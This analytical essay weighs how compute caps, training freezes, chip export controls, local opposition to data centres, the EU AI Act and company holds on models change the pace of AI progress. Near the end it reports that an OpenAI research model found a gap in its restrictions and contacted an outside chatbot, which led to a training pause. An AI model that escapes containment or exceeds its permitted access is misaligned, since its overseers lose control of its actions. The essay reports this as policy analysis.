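Larsen and Dean's proposal would directly limit how companies use compute. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. Most of the rest goes to filters against misuse or sits idle. Capping the share spent on making models more capable at 15% would force the company to move more than three-quarters of that compute to other uses. The company could still earn money from the moved compute by serving more customers.

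The formula for the tenfold cut allows a rough check of the one-year estimate. Reducing research's share of the company's compute from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, a 4.3-fold cut slows it about threefold, as long as the company's total compute stays the same. But the cap limits only the share, so research compute would still grow with the total. If the total tripled every year, research compute would return to its original level after about 16 months. A delay of roughly a year is therefore plausible, but a much longer one would require tightening the cap over time or limiting total compute.

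In July the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would have a similar effect. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumed that the safety research would also produce some ideas about capabilities, equivalent to about another 5% of compute. The total of about 10% is a 6.4-fold cut from the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example. By the same formula, progress would be about four times slower at first.

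A fixed share adds most of its delay at the lower levels of capability, because it slows every stage of progress by a similar factor and the early stages are the longest. Tripling a one-year stage adds two years, while tripling a one-month stage adds only two months. The AI Futures Project saw this as a weakness, because it considers the later stages more dangerous and thinks that more capable models could help with safety research if there were time. A waiting period, by contrast, has most of its effect at the higher levels.

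When the rule starts matters for the same reason. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will fully automate software engineering. A cap that began well before then would mainly delay that automation, and would add less time to the period of rapid progress afterwards.

Companies could also get around a limit on research compute. An outside firm might use a company's model to produce training data and sell the data back, so the research would be recorded as service to a customer. A company could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Even if a company had to spend all its compute on customers, its staff could keep finding ways to run models with less compute and could prepare data for use when the rule ended. The delays above don't account for the overhang this might create, or for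 a rival country that continued its AI research.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experimental compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. In the model behind the tenfold-cut estimate, human and AI researchers also contribute, but experimental compute has almost all the weight once AI begins to accelerate research. Others expect large numbers of AI researchers to make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them better or learning more from small ones. This disagreement affects the estimated delay more than any other.

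Whitfill and colleagues showed in an appendix how researchers would enter their equations. If L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and α is its weight compared with experimental compute, then

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × ((1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L)

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute have each provided half of past progress. Suppose also that a law halves the growth of compute, while research labour keeps growing as fast as compute did before the law. If a milestone would otherwise take 35 months (five doublings of seven months each), the delay depends on α as follows.

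| Weight of labour in finding algorithms | Months per doubling under the law | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only experiments matter) | 14 | 35 months |
| ½ | 11 | 21 months |
| 1 (only researchers matter) | 9 | 12 months |

The law causes a delay even in the last row, because it still slows the growth of training runs. But the table assumes that labour grows at a steady rate. If better algorithms produce better AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms, labour could grow faster and faster on the same number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues call this a software-only singularity and assume in their model that it doesn't happen. If it did, a law that limited only the growth of compute might delay the later milestones by very little.

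The strongest evidence that AI researchers speed up AI progress comes from METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. Zvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

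This makes it hard to argue that research labour does not matter at all. However, Anthropic's AI researchers have plenty of chips, so the finding does not show how well they would do without those chips.

An earlier METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, was less favourable to AI models as researchers. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including compute, to shorten the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. Each 1% improvement by human contributors had cost roughly $2,500, mostly in working time. The best two AI models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the others did worse. AI was better value than people only on small budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the result is better evidence of how AI falls behind on larger projects than of what it can do now.

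Adding researchers, whether human or AI, also helps only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a second team adds nothing if it only repeats the first team's work. How much a million AI researchers speed up progress therefore depends on how many different useful tasks a company can divide its research into. If many of those tasks have to wait for the result of the same large experiment, compute remains the bottleneck.

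Which rule causes the most delay also depends on whether AI researchers can replace experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a waiting period achieves little, since a better AI researcher would have to wait for the same experiments. If AI researchers can replace experiments, a waiting period keeps the best of them from doing research for months. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the resulting delay would then probably be too low, because its model gives experimental compute so much weight. A cap on research compute would cause some delay in either case, since it also covers the chips that AI researchers run on.

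## Can a restriction bring the transition sooner?

Most estimates of delay assume that a limit stays in force and that nobody expected it. But when a limit ends, developers can start using capacity that built up while it was in force, and expecting a limit can make them hurry to act before it starts. A ban can also convince each rival that the other is cheating. Some rules speed up a technology by making clear what companies may build.

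### Unused capacity

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman measures this unused capacity, or overhang, by how much leading developers could quickly scale up training compute if the rules allowed it.

Suppose a government freezes the maximum size of training runs for three years, while the largest run a company could afford keeps growing fourfold a year. The actual growth rate since 2010 has been about 4.5-fold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). When the freeze ends, a company can afford a run 64 times larger than the old limit. If capability depends only on the size of the run, the delay depends on how much of that 64-fold increase developers can use at once.

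| Lost progress recovered at once | First run after the freeze | 16-fold run | 256-fold run | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | – | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| None | Same size as before | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| Half | 8 times larger | Year 3.5 | Year 5.5 | 2 years |
| Five-sixths | 32 times larger | Year 3 | Year 4.5 | 1.5 years |
| All | 64 times larger | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |

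With no catch-up, every later milestone is delayed by the full three years. With complete catch-up, the 256-fold run happens on its original date, but the 16-fold run is still a year late because nobody could legally do it before year 3.

No row puts a milestone earlier than it would have been without the freeze. For a freeze to bring one forward, it would have to leave the field with more than it would otherwise have had, such as better algorithms or more competing developers. Stein-Perlman considered whether companies barred from larger training runs would work on algorithms instead, and doubted that their staff and money would shift so easily. An increase in competitors seems more likely. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's worry that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ends.

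### How much would developers recover?

An overhang matters only if the limit ends suddenly or people evade it. Stein-Perlman writes that a limit could end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a shock from a foreign rival. A limit that rises gradually releases the built-up capacity a little at a time.

Even if the restriction ended suddenly, developers would probably not make up all the progress they had lost. A company learns from each large training run how to do the next one, so a first attempt at 64 times the old size would waste some compute. The company would also have gone three years without better models, which speed up research, bring in revenue, attract staff and generate data.

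The fourfold growth in the example depends heavily on rising budgets. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If investors kept budgets level during the freeze, the first run afterwards could be only 2.2 times the old limit, rather than 64 times.

A freeze on the size of training runs lets companies use better algorithms immediately, but under a ban on more capable models, those improvements would accumulate unused until it was lifted. At the commonly cited rate of about threefold a year, three years of improvements would be equivalent to another 27-fold increase in compute.

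Progress on algorithms would probably continue under many compute limits. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and checked how many would have been possible under various caps. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow this progress dramatically, although caps near a thousand H100 chips might do so by 2028, as typical experiments grow. Whitfill and colleagues were less optimistic in their model about research on few chips.

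Better algorithms can also make a limit on compute ineffective while it is still in force. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the low rate, and at the high rate it would need only one, which inspectors could not find.

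In two models, a delayed company makes up much of the lost time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic recovers more than nine-tenths of the time lost to its six-week pretraining delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a longer pause at a later stage, when AI has just fully automated software engineering. At full speed, the company needs 18 more months to build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

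Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Research speed from compute therefore doubles every 12 months. If the company pauses for the first 12 months and finishes in month T, the research it does after the pause must equal what it would have done in the original 18 months:

2^(T ÷ 12) − 2^(12 ÷ 12) = 2^(18 ÷ 12) − 2^0

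The speed-up from more capable models cancels out because it depends on the company's progress, not on the date. Solving the equation gives T = 23.2, so a 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months. The company restarts from where it stopped, but with four times as many chips, so it makes the same progress in 11.2 months instead of 18. This result depends on chips continuing to arrive at full pace while the company has paused improving its models.

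### The search for earlier overhangs

Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He looked for the same pattern of a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend, but found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and, apart from a record in 1947, did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly within two years. The record still did not quite reach its old trend, and progress soon stopped again. The graph for optical cables fits the pattern better, but that pause was technical, because the next design needed three changes to work at the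 same time.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 and then ended completely. Factories in general became much more efficient in those years, so alcohol might have become suddenly cheap once the ban ended. He could not find the prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. Biotechnology has no clear overhang either. American stem cell research, for example, recovered only to about its expected level.

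He suggested several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with recombinant DNA. Investors and students leave a field that looks doomed, and staff are slow to come back. Makers of the input also lose a customer, so the input improves more slowly.

The last two reasons have become weaker for AI since Heninger wrote. AI companies now earn large revenues, and a freeze that covered only training would let them keep buying chips to serve customers. They could switch those chips to training on the day the freeze ended. Few technologies in Heninger's graphs had an input that their makers could redirect so quickly, so the search's failure to find a case is a reason to doubt that AI would catch up completely, but not a reason to expect no catch-up at all.

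### Less time where it matters most

A catch-up could do harm even if it leaves the final date later than before. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the blogger felipecalerof argued that delay is most valuable in "critical windows", ranges of capabilities close enough to the danger for preparation to work well, but not yet far into it. Safety researchers in such a window can experiment on models much like the dangerous ones and use those models to help with the work.

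Suppose the window in the invented example lies between the 16-fold and the 256-fold run. Without a freeze, society spends two years in it. If there is a freeze and developers recover five-sixths of the lost progress at once, society leaves the window half a year later but spends only a year and a half in it. The freeze has added time before the window, when people knew less about the problem, and shortened the time inside it.

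This happens only if the jump lands in the window. If developers recover half the lost progress, they land below the window and then pass through it at the usual speed, which still takes the full two years. So felipecalerof thought a short pause did least harm when it ended long before the window, because the overhang would have time to run out. He preferred a cap that rises slowly while models pass through the window. He added that the overhang might grow more slowly in a very long slowdown, because chip makers with fewer orders would improve their products less.

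He still saw a case for a full pause if danger appears suddenly at some capability level, if it comes without warning signs, or if the necessary preparation would take more time than any slowdown could provide.

In a version of Gan's model where safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from an assumed 75%. This is because the company passes through the later stages faster and so spends fewer months operating each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model in use during the pause is already dangerous. These results assume that each step to a stronger model is equally dangerous however fast the company takes it. People who fear an overhang doubt this.

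The disagreement is about how people would use the time in the window. Even felipecalerof accepted that staying in it without doing useful work could make things worse, because thieves would have longer to steal the models. A shorter window is a loss if safety research is productive, and possibly a gain if it isn't.

### A rush before the ban

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named a problem with climate policy the "green paradox." The owner of an oil field can sell oil now or later. An owner who expects strict limits in ten years will expect oil to be worth less by then, so it makes sense to pump more today. The extra supply lowers today's price, and people burn more oil before the law takes effect.

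Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. On days when traders' bets implied a higher chance that the bill would become law, the price of oil for future delivery fell, with the largest drops for the most distant delivery dates. From these price changes, they calculated that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%.

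Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, studied coal and the collapse of the Senate's climate effort in 2010. He estimated that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by that April, or about 0.2% of annual American emissions. He inferred this from market prices, and the effect is small compared with the emissions a strict law could prevent over decades.

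Landowners have rushed more visibly to get ahead of a restriction. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, where owners could lose the right to cut their trees if a protected woodpecker moved in. Owners with woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut, and they cut younger trees.

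People will rush to act before a restriction only if they have warning of it, can go faster, and can keep the benefit once it begins. A law that exempted models that already existed would let AI companies keep the benefit. But AI companies can't speed up nearly as easily as oil producers can increase output, because they are already racing one another with all the chips they can get.

The European Union's AI Act provided a small test of whether companies hurry to release models before a restriction takes effect. Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 got two extra years to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after that date and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after, so neither company seems to have thought the exemption worth hurrying for. But the duties were fairly light, and a cap on training would give companies a much stronger motive to hurry.

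Chip buyers have behaved more as the green paradox predicts. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. The United States tightened the controls that October. Such stockpiling can bring some training forward, but it does not give the buyers more chips in the long run if the controls hold.

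### Secrecy and suspicion

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons. The convention had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, but its largest expansion came after the signing. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its scientists tried to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, and engineers built a plant in Kazakhstan that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's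 deputy director from 1988, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that about 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its height.

Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. In December 1991 he visited several American sites with an inspection team, found no weapons programme, and changed his mind. He moved to the United States the following year. American intelligence may have encouraged this suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American programme still existed.

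The convention was probably not the main cause of the expansion. Soviet biologists, including Yuri Ovchinnikov, were telling the leadership at the time that genetic engineering would transform these weapons and that the country was falling behind, which would have been a reason to spend more even without the ban. But the ban increased the reward for cheating, since a country that secretly kept the weapons might be the only one to have them. It also made the Soviet belief about America very hard to correct, because the Americans had no routine way to prove they had stopped.

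Secrecy can speed up a rival even without a treaty. Szilárd and his colleagues arranged for papers on nuclear fission to be withheld to hinder Germany, but in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that such papers had vanished from American and British journals. He concluded correctly that the work had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. His letter may have changed little, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

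An AI ban would have this problem if governments could not observe what it prohibited, such as a kind of research inside data centres. A government that sees a rival's chips running may assume the rival is doing the banned research.

### Clear rules

Companies sometimes hold back because they do not know what a regulator will demand. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) studied this uncertainty for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first device of a new type spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the approval process than later devices of the same type. Stern estimated that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

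Stern found that approval times for the first device of a new type had little to do with how novel its technology was. They fell when the regulator published objective guidelines on what evidence it wanted. Smaller companies, which are least able to withstand a long wait, were also less likely to be first with a new type of device.

Devices under clear rules reached patients sooner than devices under vague rules, but not sooner than they would have with no approval process. Clear rules therefore speed up a technology only where the alternative is uncertainty, such as a company's fear of lawsuits or a later ban. The recombinant DNA guidelines may have helped in this way, by specifying which experiments laboratories could resume.

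In AI, legal clarity should affect the economic date more than the capability date. A hospital may refuse to use a capable model until it knows who is liable for mistakes, whereas frontier companies have trained new models for years without waiting for legislators. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that pacing the frontier would itself make progress faster: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". That could be true if pacing prevented a serious accident that would have provoked a much harsher law, as accidents did for nuclear power in Italy. But this is a forecast about politics, and no measurement comparable to Stern's supports it.

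### Sooner, faster or elsewhere

The evidence that a restriction can bring the transition sooner is weak. Clear rules can speed up adoption by months where uncertainty was delaying it, and an expected ban can move some activity ahead of the deadline. But none of the cases shows that a restriction made a civilian technology arrive earlier in the world. The Soviet programme comes closest to an exception, but it might have grown without the convention.

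Faster progress after a pause is much more plausible. It follows from ordinary assumptions about chips and algorithms, and in Gan's model it cancels more than half of a one-year delay. The historical record suggests that recovery is usually incomplete, though few of the technologies in it could have caught up as easily as AI. A short training freeze with a fixed end date is the most vulnerable to this catch-up if companies keep buying chips and doing research during it. A limit that also covers research compute, or that rises gradually, is less vulnerable.

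The best-supported claim is that a restriction can speed up progress in one place. Permissive countries gained a larger share of stem cell research while others restricted it, and export controls have given Chinese chip makers a stronger reason to replace foreign suppliers. Progress worldwide can still slow when one place gains. In AI, even a local gain is not guaranteed, because followers depend partly on the leader. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new models to learn from.

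## What have the restrictions already in force done to the pace of AI?

Four kinds of restriction already affect AI developers: American export controls on chips, local opposition to data centres, the European Union's AI Act, and the holds that companies have placed on their own models. Furman and colleagues could compare stem cell research with RNA interference, a related field that was not restricted, but AI has no similar field for comparison. Estimating the effect of each restriction therefore means comparing things it should have changed, such as chip supplies, building projects and release dates, with a judgment about what they would have been without it.

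### Chips for China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. A year later the government replaced the test of connection speed with one of computing power relative to chip area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again within months. That December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China.

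Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing time to China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

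| Rule | What it restricted | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both high computing power and fast connections | Buy versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Chips with high computing power for their size, and more shipments through third countries | Buy the H20, or rent better chips abroad |
| November 2026 | Large amounts of rented computing power | Rent small amounts, or use smuggled and domestic chips |

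The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards the limit, and that chips already installed can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to such a company. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

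That limit is low by 2026 standards, but it wasn't in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 750 similar chips. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so officials will have to distinguish work on those systems from training a language model.

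The new rule on remote access to chips may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department once advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, and had backed a bill to give it authority over such renting. The department now says its 2023 rule prohibited the practice all along. The new rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect, so the record so far covers only controls with a large gap in them.

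### Has China fallen further behind?

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Chinese companies would probably have had less compute than American ones even without the controls. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend about $53 billion on computing infrastructure over three years, whereas Amazon spent roughly $130 billion on buildings and equipment, including warehouses, in 2025. But a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to budget for them, so the controls may account for part of the difference in spending.

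China's lag in AI capability has stayed fairly steady. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April it tentatively concluded that the capability gap had changed little because the compute gap had changed little. In October, Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported Anthropic's view that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first had models of that class in February, eight months earlier, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate.

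This steadiness is evidence against a large effect on China's rate of progress. If the controls had made Chinese models improve at half the speed of American ones, the lag would have grown by 21 months between October 2022 and April 2026, and Epoch AI would almost certainly have noticed. A 10% slowdown would have added only about four months, which could easily go unnoticed because the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months. And if Chinese companies would have caught up with unrestricted access to chips, the controls have delayed them even if the lag has stayed constant.

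Chinese AI companies have kept pace partly by using less compute for the same result. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though their figure for o1 is speculative. The most useful method for a company with few chips is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, compared with the roughly 4 billion used to distill R1 into smaller models.

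Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets developers get several times more out of the same compute, which is not enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Distilled models also get worse as they get smaller. In a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

A company with few chips has more reason to take risks on ideas that save compute, but it can also run fewer experiments to find out which ideas work. Scarcity may therefore not have made Chinese researchers more inventive overall, though some people think it did. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. American companies can also copy whatever Chinese companies publish, so an efficient new method does not narrow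 the gap for long.

### A shortage now, an industry later

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. China's domestic supply was similar. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions worldwide.

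Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls gave Chinese chip makers a protected market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Cambricon, a Chinese competitor, had more than 40 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024.

This was only partly due to the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rule, and by 2025 Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The United States has also tried to restrict the new suppliers. It limits exports of the machines they need, and in May 2025 it warned that anyone who used Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American law.

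So both claims can be true, over different periods. So far the shortage has mattered more, because domestic factories have not replaced the chips that Chinese developers would have bought. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and may widen as American companies finish enormous new data centres. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said it may already be widening. The forecast is much less certain after that, since Chinese chip production should improve. If it does catch up, the controls will have delayed Chinese developers but also helped create a chip supplier that Washington cannot influence.

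Slowing AI progress in China doesn't necessarily slow it worldwide. American companies build the most capable models, and they have been buying nearly every advanced chip they can get. When Nvidia could not sell to China, it could use much of the same factory capacity for American customers. The export controls therefore shifted compute to American companies more than they reduced the total, and may have slightly helped the leaders. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls, according to Zvi, and sees such measures as a way to restrain China while American companies take precautions.

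### Opposition to data centres

Local governments and voters can slow AI by refusing permission to build data centres. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about these projects, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. If such opposition slows AI, it should be by reducing the growth of compute.

The best counts of lost projects predate these votes. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, found that developers cancelled at least 25 American data centres in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as the year before. Together the centres would have used 4.7 gigawatts. Data Center Watch, which tracks the protests, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. About three-quarters of that was delayed rather than blocked.

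These losses are substantial, but the industry is building on a much larger scale. OpenAI's Stargate programme alone had a target of 10 gigawatts. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta together spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 alone, whereas the value of a blocked project would have been spent over several years. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to use, and a company that one county turns away can apply in the next. The counts include projects that moved as well as those that were dropped, so they overstate the lost capacity by an unknown amount.

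Even a large permanent loss of compute would cause only a modest delay while compute is growing fast. If opponents removed a tenth of the compute that AI companies would otherwise have, the companies would be about five weeks behind if compute triples every year, or about three months behind if it grows by only 50% a year. Opposition would therefore cause a longer delay if money or electricity were already limiting growth.

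The November votes cannot have changed the pace of AI yet. Data centres take so long to build that most of the sites voters rejected would not have opened until late 2027 or 2028. By then developers will have had time to look for places that will accept them, in the United States or abroad. But if those places run out, each further refusal will reduce total capacity.

### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

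If the Act were slowing AI, Europeans should get new models later than other people, or developers should train them later. Europeans have indeed waited for several AI products, but the companies and regulators involved mostly pointed to other laws:

| Product | Approximate delay in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks offline | Data protection |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Two months after most of the world | Data protection |
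| Apple's AI features on iPhones, 2024–25 | Five months after the United States | Competition law |
| Meta's assistant, 2023–25 | 18 months after the United States | Mainly data protection |

All four delays began before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Once those duties applied, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as in the United States. Some companies may have held products back earlier because they expected the Act, but that motive would be hard to separate from worries about data protection.

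The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to move them to as late as December 2027. These rules concern how organisations use AI, so they bear on the economic date, but any effect is still to come.

The Act was always less likely to affect the capability date, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the leading developers train their models in the United States. A European rule could still slow development if a company held a model back everywhere to be able to sell it in Europe, or put off a training run for fear of a fine. None of the well-known delays fits either description. The new enforcement powers could change this, because a company has more to fear from the risk of losing the European market than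 from having to write documentation.

### Anthropic's hold on Mythos

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not offer one to the public until June. It announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Zvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

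The hold applied to release, not development, so Anthropic could keep using the model in its own research. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, expected any effect of this on later models to show within a few months. Outsiders had no access to the model's outputs, which may have slowed followers a little because they could not distil it.

At first no rival model was as good as Mythos Preview. It led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). It scored 78% on a hard programming test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58%. Meta released a new model the day after Anthropic's announcement, but it ranked only fourth among publicly available models.

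OpenAI quickly caught up in cyberattacks, the ability that had worried Anthropic most. The UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at them as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which had no active defences. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out on April 30 that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

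Anthropic's customers therefore waited about four months, but the public waited at most three for a model with similar hacking ability. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, three months is about two-thirds of a doubling. Both models were well above the trend, however, so it is a poor guide to how much the hold postponed.

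Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Some of the wait might have happened anyway. R&D World noted that Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring and would have had trouble serving such a large model to everyone. Despite the hold, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

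The US government then imposed its own, stricter hold, an export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the June 12 order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Customers kept access to the company's other models. Denying foreign researchers the newest models could slow research as well as sales, but there is no estimate of how much this order slowed either.

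### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its development twice in 2026, which goes further than delaying a release. Early in August it judged that an unreleased model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability, and told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and other research continued.

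*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped development over safety. The wait for Astra was short, as OpenAI had announced the model by early September, when its president discussed it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

The second pause was broader. On September 20 a research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Work resumed 11 days later, on October 1. The company planned a new training run instead of resuming the escaped model's, which set that project back by more than 11 days.

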